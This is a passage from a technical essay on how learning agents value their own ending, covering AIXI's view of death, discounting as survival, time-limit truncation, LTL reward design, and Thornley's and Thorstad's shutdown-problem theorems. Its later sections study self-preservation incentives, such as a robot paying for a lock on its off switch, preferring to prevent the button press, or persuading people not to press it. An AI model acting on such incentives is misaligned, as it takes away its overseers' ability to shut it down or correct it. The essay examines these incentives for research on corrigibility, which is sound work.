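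The preference can reverse even when all rewards are positive. If the designer subtracts $c$ from each reward, the values are $1 - c$ and $(2 - c)/3$, so the risky policy is better for any $c$ above 1/2. With $c = 0.6$, the rewards are 0.4 and 1.4, and the agent prefers an even chance of death at every step. Keeping all rewards positive therefore prevents an agent from choosing certain death but not from risking death.

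The fix is the same as for episodes. If the designer includes the absorbing death state in the model and shifts its reward from 0 to −3 along with the others, the risky policy has value −1/3 − 2 = −7/3. This is below the safe policy's value of −2, so the agent prefers the safe policy again.

### What a survivor learns

AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate its risk of death from experience. This is difficult because only death could reveal the risk, and the agent can't learn from its own death.

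Martin and colleagues compare the true, risky environment with a *normalised* version, made by dividing the probabilities of the next percept by their sum so that they add up to 1. In the corridor example, 0.6 and 0.3 become 2/3 and 1/3. The percepts keep the same relative odds, but the agent never dies in the normalised environment. Each time the agent survives a step on which the true risk of death was $L$, the weight of the true environment relative to the normalised one is multiplied by $1 - L$.

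Suppose a robot faces a 0.1 risk of permanent failure at each step, but starts out thinking it equally likely that there is no risk at all. Its initial estimate of the risk is 0.05. If it survives twenty steps, the weight of the risky hypothesis relative to the safe one falls to $0.9^{20}$, about 0.12, and its estimate falls to about 0.01, roughly a tenth of the true risk. Only about 12% of such robots survive that long, but all of them underestimate the risk by this much.

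Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the sequence of actions it takes tends to zero, whatever the true risk. The proof assumes that the true environment is computable and that its normalised version is among the environments AIXI considers. The result describes only the limit of an endless history. If the true risk stays at 0.1, a history almost certainly ends, so in practice no agent reaches that limit. The finite version of the result, in which agents that survive a long time are overconfident, applies to agents that could exist.

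The agent's estimate of its risk of death may not fall for actions it never takes. Suppose AIXI always takes a safe action and never jumps off a cliff, which would be certain death. The true and normalised environments make identical predictions about the safe action, so AIXI's experience never favours one over the other, and it can go on believing that the jump would kill it. As Martin and colleagues put it, AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal. Similarly, if an agent with an off switch goes a long time without being shut down, it lowers its estimate of the chance of shutdown when it acts as usual, but it may still expect to be shut down if it does something new.

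### Death or ignorance

All of this depends on reading the missing probability as death. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a summary of the paper with the perilous environment, Cole Wyeth writes that nobody has sufficiently justified this reading. *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* calls it "flawed in both directions". AIXI can represent its own destruction without missing probability, by expecting percepts to continue while its actions stop having an effect. Conversely, a program that stops making predictions may be a poor predictor, and the world may go on after its last output.

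Wyeth and Hutter therefore offer a second reading, in which the missing probability represents ignorance. If the forecast probabilities are 0.6 for one percept and 0.3 for another, the remaining 0.1 belongs somewhere among the possible continuations, but the agent doesn't know where. The agent then has a set of probability distributions over endless histories, called a *credal set*, with one distribution for each way of allocating the missing probability.

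An agent with a credal set needs a rule for choosing. Wyeth and Hutter use the *Choquet integral*, which for a utility function $u$ without negative values is

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(u \ge b)\, db$$

Here $\nu(u \ge b)$ counts only the probability that definitely belongs to histories with a utility of at least $b$. If a forecast stops after a history $h$, the missing probability counts towards level $b$ only if every endless continuation of $h$ reaches that level. The integral therefore gives $h$ the utility of its worst continuation. The integral also equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the credal set, so an agent that maximises it makes the worst case as good as possible. For true-or-false objectives, this treatment resembles the strong view of truncated histories.

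Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings give the same value when the possible rewards form a finite set that contains 0 and no negative numbers. The worst continuation then gives zero reward forever, which has the same value as death. This explains why the usual formula for AIXI's value fits both readings.

In the perilous environment, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the readings give different values. Once the forecast stops, the worst continuation still earns 1 at every step. This raises the value of the risky policy by 2/3, to 4/3, so the agent now prefers it to the safe policy. The table compares four treatments of the missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter give the values for death at zero and note that the Choquet value of the risky policy is higher. The other values are calculated from their example.

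| Treatment of the missing probability | Safe, rewards 1 and 2 | Risky, rewards 1 and 2 | Safe, after subtracting 3 | Risky, after subtracting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, always worth 0 | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Death state whose reward shifts with the others | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −7/3 |
| Ignorance, worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |
| Normalised away | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

Only the first treatment reverses the agent's preference when the rewards shift. The other three are stable, but they don't all favour the same policy. The ignorance reading and normalisation both favour the risky policy because they assume that the history really continues. If the forecast stops because the agent will be off, this assumption is false, and even the "worst case" is too optimistic. The ignorance reading also depends on which rewards the designer lists as possible. Adding 0 to the list lowers the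 risky policy's value from 4/3 to 2/3, even though the environment never gives a reward of 0.

Wyeth and Hutter see it as an advantage of the Choquet integral that, under suitable conditions, an algorithm can approximate the resulting values from below. Under the death reading, this can fail when rewards are negative. But they describe their analysis as exploratory, concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and suggest looking for a well-founded way to normalise instead. None of this helps a designer who knows that the robot has an off switch, because the missing probability then has a known cause and the designer can assign a utility to each shutdown directly.

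### Utilities for finite and endless histories together

The death reading allows such a choice for any history. Let $H$ be the set of all the agent's finite and infinite histories. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a semimeasure determines exactly one probability distribution over $H$, the one in which the probability that the history ends at $h$ equals the semimeasure loss at $h$. The agent can then take an ordinary expected value of any suitable utility function on all of $H$.

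A designer could, for example, give the robot a utility of 1 if it delivers without spilling, 0.5 if its history ends before it has delivered or spilled anything, and 0 otherwise. The Choquet integral can't represent this function because it values an unfinished history at its worst continuation. That continuation could include a spill, so the integral would assign 0 instead of 0.5. Utilities on finite histories are therefore more flexible than any rule based only on how the history might have continued.

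Some utility functions are well defined, assigning a utility to every history, but leave the agent with no optimal policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the agent can act or wait at each step, and only its first act earns anything. Acting at step $t$ earns $1 - 1/t$, with no discounting, so acting one step later is always better. For example, acting at step 10 earns 0.9, and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. But an agent that always waits for this reason earns 0.

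Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be *continuous*. Many histories, some finite and some endless, share the first $n$ steps of any given endless history. Continuity means that the highest and lowest utilities among them both approach the given history's utility as $n$ grows. The example violates this condition because the history in which the agent always waits has utility 0, but after any number of steps the agent can still act and earn nearly 1.

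Continuity guarantees that an optimal policy exists, and the argument is roughly as follows. Take a sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach the best possible level. Some of them agree with one another for longer and longer stretches, and these approach a limiting policy. If utility is continuous, the limiting policy achieves the best possible level. Continuity fails in the example, because the policies "act at step 10", "act at step 100" and so on approach the policy "never act", whose utility is not close to theirs.

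The condition also restricts the utilities a designer can assign to shutdown. The beginnings of an endless history are finite histories, so the utility of stopping after $n$ steps must approach the utility of never stopping as $n$ grows. Suppose a designer wants the robot to have a long service life followed by an orderly retirement, and assigns utility $1 - 1/n$ to switching itself off at step $n$ but 0 to running forever. The robot then has no best time to retire, because waiting one more step before switching off always yields more utility.

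F delivered and G not-spill, with value 1 if satisfied and 0 otherwise, are not continuous either. A history without a delivery has value 0, but any finite beginning of it could be followed by a delivery, which would make the value 1. Similarly, a spill could follow any finite beginning of a spill-free history. An optimal policy can still exist, because continuity is sufficient for one but not necessary. If the robot can walk the parcel over, doing so at once is optimal for F delivered. But if it has only one attempt, which succeeds with probability $1 - 1/t$ at step $t$, waiting another step always improves its chance of success, so no policy is optimal, as in Wyeth and Hutter's example.

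Discounting restores an optimum in that example. The discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous, because the weight of everything after step $n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. If acting at step $t$ earns $(1 - 1/t) \times 0.9^{t-1}$, the agent gets 0.540 at step 3, 0.547 at step 4 and 0.525 at step 5, so it should act at step 4. Replacing the discount with a 0.1 chance of shutdown between steps, with shutdown worth 0, gives the same expected rewards.

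## Discounting, and learning endless objectives from episodes

A constant chance of shutdown can replace any discount factor γ in this way, not only 0.9. Suppose the robot collects $r_0$ at once, and after each step its history ends with probability $1-\gamma$, whatever the robot does. It collects $r_t$ only if it survives $t$ times in a row, which has probability $\gamma^t$. If whatever follows the end is worth zero, its expected undiscounted sum of rewards is

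$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

which is the discounted return. The expected number of steps is $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. A *hazard* (the chance of ending at each step) of 0.01 therefore gives an expected life of 100 steps, and a hazard of 0.001 gives 1,000.

The derivation assumes that the robot can't affect the hazard. If it can, discounting and survival are no longer equivalent.

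### When the agent can change the hazard

Suppose the robot earns 1 per step and can buy a lock for its off switch, which lowers the hazard from 0.01 to 0.001. The table gives the expected return of three robots that value the future differently.

| How the robot values the future | Without the lock | With the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted sum until shutdown | 100 | 1,000 |
| Discount of 0.99, no shutdown in its model | 100 | 100 |
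| Discount of 0.99, shutdown also in its model | about 50 | about 91 |

The robot in the top row treats γ as its chance of survival and would sacrifice up to 900 units of reward for the lock. The robot in the middle row would sacrifice nothing, because its γ stays at 0.99 whatever it does. The robot in the bottom row multiplies the discount by the chance of survival, so its return at a hazard of 0.01 is $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.99)$, and it would sacrifice about 41 units for the lock. A fixed discount therefore weakens the incentive to avoid a real shutdown but doesn't remove it. If the designer chose 0.99 to represent the chance of shutdown and also put shutdown in the model, the return in the bottom row includes the same hazard twice.

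With a reward of −1 per step, every value in the table changes sign, and the robots that model shutdown would give up some reward to make shutdown more likely.

### Average reward

Some researchers drop discounting for agents that run indefinitely and use the *average reward* instead, which is the limit of

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\text{E}(r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{N-1})$$

as $N$ grows, where E stands for the expected value. (If the averages never settle, the usual definition takes the lowest level to which they keep returning.)

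No finite stretch of a history affects the long-run average reward. A robot that earns 1 per step for 1,000 steps and is then off forever at reward 0 has an average of $1000/N$ after $N$ steps, which tends to 0. A robot that stays on forever and earns only 0.01 per step does better, with an average of 0.01. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the first robot does better, because its return is almost 100 and the second's is 1. The discounted return ranks the two robots the same way as the average only if γ is above about 0.99999.

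If the robot ends up off for good, its average reward therefore equals the reward in the absorbing state. If that reward is 0, any policy that stays on and earns a positive average is better than one that ends in shutdown, so average-optimal agents have a reason to avoid shutdown. If the reward is 0.5 per step while off, the robot prefers shutdown unless it can average more than 0.5 by working. If every policy eventually ends in shutdown, all of them have the same average, so the criterion can't distinguish ten years of careful service from smashing every cup on the first day.

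Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, argue for using average reward in tasks that continue indefinitely. Discounting favours short-term gains, and moving γ closer to 1 to compensate makes learning slow and unstable. How close γ must be also depends on the environment, which the learner doesn't know. In the example above, the threshold of 0.99999 depends on how many steps the first robot works before it stops.

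### When a time limit is not an end

A robot meant to run for years usually learns in short episodes, because restarting it in different places exposes it to more situations. A time limit cuts each episode off. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, explains what goes wrong when a learning program treats this cut-off as the true end of the task.

Many learning algorithms keep an estimate $v(s)$ of the return that follows each state $s$. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, they move $v(s)$ towards the target $r + \gamma v(s')$. Using one estimate to improve another is called *bootstrapping*. At a true end, no more reward follows, so the target is just $r$.

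Suppose the robot stays in one state, earning 1 per step for its reports, with γ = 0.99. Its return over endless time is 100. Now suppose training stops it every 100 steps, and the program treats each stop as an end. One update in a hundred then has the target 1, and the others have the target $1 + 0.99v$. The estimate settles around the solution of

$$v = 1 + 0.99 \times 0.99 \times v$$

which is about 50, as in the bottom row of the table. Without a clock, the learner can't tell the time limit from a hazard of 0.01.

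This apparent hazard also depends on the agent's behaviour. In an example from Pardo and colleagues, an agent that stays in its starting state for a whole episode of $T$ steps estimates that a step from that state ends the episode with probability $1/T$. If it always leaves immediately, it estimates that probability as zero.

The corrected target is $r$ only when the environment itself ends the history, and $r + \gamma v(s')$ at a cut-off. The robot's estimate then settles at 100. For a whole episode of $T$ steps, the corrected value is the discounted sum of the rewards plus $\gamma^T v(s_T)$, where $s_T$ is the last state.

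If the limit is part of the task, the histories are complete, and this correction would be a mistake. The agent then needs to know how much time remains. In one of Pardo and colleagues' examples, an agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump into a trap, which earns 1 immediately but loses 1 per step from then on. The best policy is to jump at the last moment. An agent that can't observe the time can't learn this, and the best it can do is never jump. Bacchiani's agents, which have LTLf objectives and episodes of fixed length, avoid the problem by learning a separate set of values for each time step.

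The experiments used learning algorithms that were current in 2017. In a small grid, each move gave a reward of -1, one goal gave 50, another gave 20, and episodes lasted three steps. The standard learner always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to get there. A learner with a clock stayed where it was in such cases. A learner that bootstrapped at the cut-off and had no clock learned to head for the goal with the reward of 50, which is the best policy without a time limit.

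On Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, the learner with a clock threw itself forward just before time ran out. This gained distance, but it would have fallen if the simulation had continued. The learner that bootstrapped trained on episodes of a few hundred steps and could then hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. These results show the difference between the two tasks more than which method is better, because jumping at the end is the right policy for a task that ends there.

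Gym, the software library behind these experiments, reported both kinds of ending with a single signal, *done*. Its successor, Gymnasium, returns two signals, though a learning program still has to use them correctly. *Terminated* means the environment reached a true end, and *truncated* means something outside the environment's model, usually a time limit, cut the episode off.

An operator who presses the off switch during training creates the same problem. The robot learns the value its state would have had without the interruption if the program records the shutdown as truncation, but learns that its rewards stop there if the program records it as termination. Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping whenever something other than the environment ends the episode. That suits a switch used only in the laboratory, but a switch that people will also use after deployment is arguably part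 of the environment.

### Turning a formula into rewards

For an agent to learn an LTL objective from rewards, a designer has to derive the rewards from the formula. The usual method runs a Büchi automaton alongside the robot, and the policy can depend on the states of both. In the version used here, transitions are accepting instead of states. For GF report, every report triggers an accepting transition. The properties that Büchi automata can recognise are called *omega-regular*, and they include everything LTL can express.

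Giving a reward of 1 for each accepting transition can favor a policy that is less likely to satisfy the objective, as Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) explain in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. For example, suppose one policy is certain to produce an accepting transition every ten steps, while another has a 0.5 probability of producing one at every step and a 0.5 probability of never producing any. The first policy satisfies the objective with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5, but their average rewards per step are 0.1 and 0.5. The objective only requires accepting transitions to keep occurring, however infrequently.

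Their solution adds a small chance of ending at every accepting transition. The transition leads to a new target state with probability $1-\zeta$, where ζ is slightly below 1, and otherwise continues as before. The learner maximises its probability of reaching the target. A history with $n$ accepting transitions reaches the target with probability $1-\zeta^n$, and one with infinitely many reaches it with probability 1. The reliable policy therefore scores 1 and the other 0.5, which are the right values.

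For a fixed ζ, the score can still be too high. Suppose the robot can either send 100 reports and then run out of power for good, or first try to connect to a charging station. Connecting succeeds with probability 0.5, and the robot can then report forever. If it fails, the robot breaks before sending any reports. Only the charging policy can satisfy GF report. But with ζ = 0.99, sending 100 reports reaches the target with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, about 0.63, so the learner chooses that policy. With ζ = 0.999, that probability falls to about 0.10, and the learner correctly chooses the charging policy. As *Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular Specifications on Continuous-Time MDP* (2023) explains, the excess comes from accepting transitions that the agent takes but cannot repeat forever, and it disappears as ζ approaches 1.

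When ζ is close to 1, though, the learner rarely reaches the target and so rarely gets any feedback. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) therefore keep the chance of ending but give a reward of 1 for every accepting transition. A policy's expected total reward is then exactly $1/(1-\zeta)$ times its probability of reaching the target, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

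They also show that the designer can leave out the random ending and discount instead. The first accepting transition earns a reward of 1, the next $\zeta$, the next $\zeta^2$, and so on, because $\zeta^i$ is the probability that the run would have survived the first $i$ of them. This is the same equivalence between discounting and survival, except that the discount applies at each accepting transition instead of each step. A robot that reports once a day and one that reports once a minute therefore get the same total if both continue forever.

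The chance of ending exists only in the learner's calculations and is unrelated to an off switch. If the robot is switched off for good, no more accepting transitions for GF report occur, so its score stops growing. By contrast, *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems* (Wells, Kavraki and colleagues, 2020) lets the policy choose when to end, much like the *stop* action in LTLf synthesis.

### Discounted and geometric LTL

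Another approach changes the logic. In *geometric LTL*, each temporal operator expires with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step. F delivered holds if the delivery happens before the operator expires, and G not-spill holds if no spill happens before then. If the first delivery is at step $k$, F delivered therefore holds with probability $\gamma^k$, and if the first spill is at step $k$, G not-spill holds with probability $1-\gamma^k$. *Discounted LTL* can assign these numbers directly as degrees of satisfaction, without random expiry.

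With discounting, "eventually" means something like "soon". Coffee that arrives after ninety years satisfies F delivered, but its discounted value is almost nothing, which is an improvement. But the robot will also accept more risk to save time. With γ = 0.99, a certain delivery at step 100 is worth about 0.37 and an even chance of delivery at step 1 is worth about 0.50, so the robot prefers the even chance, whereas under ordinary LTL it would prefer the certain delivery.

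The rule for histories that end also matters less the later they end. If the robot has neither delivered nor spilled anything by step $n$, later events can change either value by at most $\gamma^n$. At step 500 that is less than 0.01, so if a shutdown ends the history then, it makes little difference whether we count the history as complete or truncated. With discounting, the values of F delivered and G not-spill are continuous in Wyeth and Hutter's sense, which they are not in ordinary LTL.

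### Which objectives finite experience can teach

This difference affects what an agent can learn. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) ask when a learner can guarantee a good policy after limited experience. The designer picks a tolerance $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy's chance of satisfying the formula must be within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, and that number must be enough for every environment of that size.

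They prove that such a learner exists for an LTL formula exactly when the formula is *finitary*, meaning that some fixed number of initial steps always determines whether the formula holds. "No spill in the first 100 steps" is finitary. No learner can give this guarantee for F delivered, G not-spill, GF report or FG parked, because none of them is finitary.

The proof uses two environments that can look alike for a long time. Suppose the robot is in a lobby with two doors that usually stick, and each attempt at either door lets it through with probability $p$. In building 1, the left door leads to the recipient and the right door leads to a stairwell with no way back. In building 2, the doors are swapped. The best policy in either building is to keep trying the recipient's door, which leads to a delivery with probability 1, while a robot that keeps trying the other door never delivers.

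Until a door opens, the two buildings produce identical data. With $N$ attempts, the probability that neither door opens is $(1-p)^N$. In that case the learner can only guess, and no guess is close to optimal in both buildings. In at least one of them, its probability of failure is therefore at least half of $(1-p)^N$. To keep this below δ, it needs

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For δ = 0.1, this is about 160 attempts if $p$ is 0.01, 1,600 if $p$ is 0.001, and 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since $p$ is unknown, no fixed number of attempts is enough for every building. The result holds even if the learner can restart the robot or repeatedly sample any action in any state.

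The same buildings work for G not-spill if the stairwell always causes a spill. More generally, Yang and colleagues show that every LTL formula that isn't finitary has an infinite history in which, at every step, some later event could still reverse the verdict. For G not-spill, one such history is waiting in the lobby forever without a spill, because a spill could still happen after any number of steps. They label the lobby so that waiting there produces the repeating part of such a history, and let one door lead to the event that reverses the verdict.

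Discounting makes the problem easier because slow events matter less. With γ = 0.99, trying the right door forever gives discounted F delivered a value of about 0.09 if $p$ is 0.001, and about 0.0001 if $p$ is one in a million. If the doors are so stiff that the learner can't tell them apart, choosing the wrong one lowers the value by less than ε. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the methods with a parameter like ζ are learnable in this sense for any fixed value of the parameter. But these methods would guarantee a good policy only for the relaxed objective, and the charging example shows that such a policy can be bad for the original formula.

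A designer can also get a guarantee by knowing more about the environment. For example, if no possible transition has a probability below 0.01, there can be no very stiff doors, and a learner can work out how much experience it needs. Alternatively, the learner can report the smallest ε it can establish, although in the worst case this is 1, which guarantees nothing.

### Learning in a single run without resets

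Kazemi and colleagues remove the episodes and have the agent learn in one uninterrupted run. They restrict the objectives to *absolute liveness* properties, which stay true when any finite beginning is added to a history that satisfies them. F delivered, GF report and FG parked qualify. G not-spill doesn't, because the added beginning could contain a spill. They also assume that the environment is *communicating*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy.

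Even in such an environment, a learner can get stuck because of the automaton. For the objective "FG parked or FG not-parked", the automaton makes an irreversible guess about which half will come true. The robot can still drive anywhere, but the learner can't explore the other guess without a new episode. Kazemi and colleagues therefore give the agent an extra action that resets the automaton and leaves the robot where it is. This is legitimate because an absolute liveness property still holds when any finite beginning is added to a run that satisfies it, and everything before the last reset is such a beginning. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and a penalty for each reset, large enough that resetting forever is never worthwhile.

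The agent then maximises its average reward. Rewarding accepting transitions misled the agent in the earlier example, where one policy had a 0.5 chance of never producing any. That can't happen in a communicating environment, because the agent can always leave an unproductive region, and an average-optimal policy does. The highest probability of satisfying the objective is therefore either 0 or 1.

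Kazemi and colleagues compared this method experimentally with two older ones, including the one that uses ζ. On each problem, they tried 200 combinations of settings per method, with 10 million steps per combination and no resets of the environment. On many problems, the older methods failed with every combination, while the new method always had some combinations that satisfied the objective with probability 1. When the older methods were allowed resets, training times were comparable overall. The new method was much faster on a small ice-lake grid (1 second against 10 and 20) but slower on a grid with 1,296 states (16 seconds against about 3).

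This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues' result, because the method only guarantees that the learner eventually converges and doesn't say how long that takes. The method also doesn't cover an agent that people can switch off for good, because an environment is not communicating if the robot can enter an off state that it never leaves. Kazemi and colleagues extend the method to environments that also contain states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy, but an avoidable permanent shutdown doesn't meet this condition either. An inevitable one does, but every policy then ends in the same off state, so either all policies satisfy GF report or none do.

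Average reward can also make odd policies optimal. Suppose the robot must satisfy GF report and, as a second priority, maximize its average reward, earning 1 for each step it spends carrying parcels. Each report takes two steps, during which it earns nothing. If it reports after every $k$ steps of carrying, its average reward is $k/(k+2)$, which increases with $k$. It is therefore optimal to let the gaps between reports grow without limit. The robot still sends infinitely many reports and its average reward is 1, but during the long gaps its control desk would probably conclude that it had broken down.

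## Why an agent may have a stake in its own shutdown

Several of the objectives above gave the robot a reason to block its off switch, or to get somebody to press it. Each case depended on a particular formula or reward, but Thornley (2024) argues in *The shutdown problem* that it is difficult to design an objective without such an incentive, because the incentive follows from general conditions on preferences that most useful agents would meet.

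The *shutdown problem* is the problem of designing an agent that

1. shuts down when somebody presses its shutdown button;
2. doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

A robot that never does anything meets the first two conditions but not the third. The problem concerns agents that model the button and can affect it. A game-playing program that does not model being switched off is easy to shut down, whatever its goals are.

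### Three actions and six premises

Thornley considers an agent choosing between three actions. If it chooses *Leave*, it expects somebody to press the shutdown button with probability $g$. *Prevent* lowers this probability to $f$, and *Cause* raises it to $h$. If somebody presses the button, the agent shuts down immediately. Otherwise, it keeps running. The actions differ only in how they affect the probability that somebody presses the button.

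A *lottery* gives each possible history a probability. Let $P$ be the lottery the agent expects if somebody presses the button, and $U$ the one it expects if nobody does. The theorem has six premises:

- *Menu-independence*: whether the agent prefers one lottery to another doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$, and $Y$ at least as much as $Z$, it likes $X$ at least as much as $Z$.
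- *Monotonicity*: the agent prefers $X$ to $Y$ exactly when it prefers a larger chance of $X$, with $Y$ otherwise, to a smaller one.
- *Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries*: if the agent is indifferent between two parts of a lottery, it doesn't mind if probability moves from one to the other.
- *Backward induction*: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and uses these predictions to evaluate its present actions.
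- *Indifference to attempted button manipulation*: the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in which of the three actions it chose.

The conclusion is that an agent that prefers $U$ to $P$ reliably chooses Prevent, and one that prefers $P$ to $U$ reliably chooses Cause.

Histories include the agent's actions, so each action leads to its own version of $P$ and $U$. By the last premise, the agent is indifferent between matching histories in the three versions of $P$, and the premise about shifted lotteries extends this indifference to the versions as a whole. The same holds for $U$. By transitivity, an agent that prefers $U$ to $P$ under one action does so under all three. Monotonicity then implies that it prefers a chance $f$ of $P$ to a chance $g$ or $h$. By backward induction, the agent sees its actions as these lotteries, so it prefers Prevent. The proof needs menu-independence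 because the agent never chooses directly between $U$ and $P$, only between mixtures of them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the first five premises for the sake of argument and disputes the last. He notes that decision theorists have challenged several of the others, including Ken Binmore on backward induction, Larry Temkin on transitivity and Amartya Sen on menu-independence. Thornley doubts that giving up any of these would be an easy way out. An agent without backward induction wouldn't think even one step ahead, for example, and it is hard to see how it could be useful. (Thorstad's restatement of monotonicity uses "at least as good" instead of "prefers". That version is too weak for the theorem, because an agent could then prefer $U$ to $P$ and still be indifferent between Prevent and Leave.)

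### One case in numbers

The theorem doesn't need numerical utilities, but an example with invented numbers makes it easier to follow. Suppose the robot values a history by the number of parcels delivered. It has delivered 10 today and will deliver 50 more if nobody presses the button, so $U$ is worth 60 and $P$ is worth 10. Let $f$ = 0.1, $g$ = 0.3 and $h$ = 0.8. Leave is then worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 60 = 45. The table also shows what happens if the designer adds a bonus for being shut down.

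| Bonus for shutdown | Value of $P$ | Prevent | Leave | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 55 | 45 | 20 |
| 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 70 | 80 | 62 | 66 | 76 |

The robot has no reason to interfere only if the bonus is exactly 50. If a second lift then opens and the robot could deliver 55 more parcels, $U$ is worth 65, and the robot again prefers to prevent the button from being pressed.

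Thornley's second theorem shows that this problem extends beyond bonuses. It adds the premise of *completeness*, which means that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in each history, and prefers more facts to fewer among histories of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short history with three facts and a long one with one fact, then by transitivity it prefers a long history with two facts to the same short one. So for each short history, there is at most one long history to which the agent is indifferent. It can therefore be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long history, and must have a preference in at least 30. Together with the first theorem, these preferences give the agent many occasions to interfere with the button.

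Thornley's condition POST is based on giving up completeness. Stuart Armstrong's 2015 proposal gives up menu-independence instead, using a correcting term that keeps shutdown and continuing equally attractive as circumstances change.

### What a patient agent would pay

The first theorem assumes that the robot gives up nothing to interfere with the button. In the case without a bonus, preventing the press gains the robot 10 parcels, so it would leave the button alone if interfering meant giving up 12. A designer could hope that interfering always loses the robot more than it gains.

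Thornley's third theorem shows why patience makes this hope less secure. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1, which takes little patience. If it is also indifferent between being off at step 2 and being on but discovering nothing, it prefers 101 facts at step 2 to 50 facts at step 1 followed by shutdown. It would therefore give up 50 facts, and everything it could have done with the resources they took, to still be running at step 2.

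The assumption about step 2 is again that the value after the end is zero. If the agent instead valued shutdown at 150 facts, it would want to be shut down and would give up facts to make that happen. The general theorem allows for both cases. Whenever a patient agent with complete and transitive preferences would trade early results for later ones, it would also make a comparable sacrifice either to avoid a shutdown or to cause one.

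Making the agent more impatient helps, but also makes it less useful. With a discount factor below about 0.495, the agent would refuse to trade 50 facts for 101, but it would also refuse to wait one step to double its results.

The designer could instead try to make the sixth premise false by training the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley sees two problems with this. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods of interference that came up in training and not the many others, such as persuading people not to press the button. Or its aversion might be strong enough in training but too weak when it later finds an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals. Nobody can currently inspect a trained system well enough to rule out either problem.

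### What changes when somebody asks

Thorstad asks more narrowly whether an agent would resist shutdown when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe and people ask it to stop. He drops the ban on causing shutdown, since it might be good for such an agent to encourage its own shutdown.

Thorstad's main objection is that the theorem concerns what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it for anything. His dog would rather eat what it has found in the street than drop it, but prefers to drop it once he tells it to. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to stop if asked. Thorstad therefore adds an earlier moment to Thornley's model, when a person may ask the agent to shut down.

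People rarely shut down a useful machine for no reason, so a shutdown request should make the agent think it more likely that continuing would be disastrous. Suppose the robot values a disaster at −1,000. If the chance of one is $p$, continuing is worth $60(1-p) - 1000p$, which is less than the 10 that shutdown is worth once $p$ exceeds about 0.047. A request that raises $p$ past this point makes the robot prefer shutdown. The theorem still applies, because its lotteries represent the agent's current beliefs, but it now implies that the robot will choose Cause.

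This depends on the robot caring about the disaster. If it values only parcels, it learns from the request only that somebody is more likely to press the button. Suppose the request raises $g$ from 0.3 to 0.9 and Prevent still lowers it to 0.1. The robot's gain from preventing the press then rises from 10 to 40, so asking it to stop gives it a stronger incentive to interfere.

Requests also become part of the history. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes won't be indifferent between obeying a request and working against it, so it violates the sixth premise without any specific training about buttons. But this preference, like the dog's, meets only the first of Thornley's conditions. A dog that drops things when told to can still do better by staying out of earshot. The agent will avoid blocking requests only if it wants the information they carry or objects to blocking them.

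Even an agent whose objective is to help may not defer to a human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and an AI assistant, each with private information. In the pairs of policies with the highest payoff, giving either side more information can either increase or decrease how often the assistant defers. For example, a robot with information that the brakes are fixed might discount a shutdown request from an operator who lacks that information.

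Thorstad responds to Thornley's worries about training that an agent can be less than perfectly obedient and still be far from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe. This is a fair criticism of using the theorem to predict catastrophes, but Thornley's own claim is more modest. An agent that meets the six premises and has a preference about the button will act on that preference, so someone has to explain why a particular agent lacks the preference or violates a premise. The agent might care about people's wishes, which is a possible explanation, but that possibility doesn't show that training will produce such an agent.

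### Counting rewards around an absorbing state

Thornley starts from an agent's preferences, whereas Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) count the rewards an agent could have. They model shutdown as an absorbing state in a Markov decision process, with a reward like any other state, and conclude that average-optimal policies tend to avoid it. Thorstad (2026) examines their argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

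Suppose the robot can move freely among nine rooms and stay in any of them forever, or enter the absorbing off state. Each of these ten states has a different reward. Under average reward, the best policy is to go to the state with the highest reward and stay there. The off state has the highest reward in only one-tenth of the possible ways to assign the ten rewards to the states, so the best policy keeps the robot on in the other nine-tenths.

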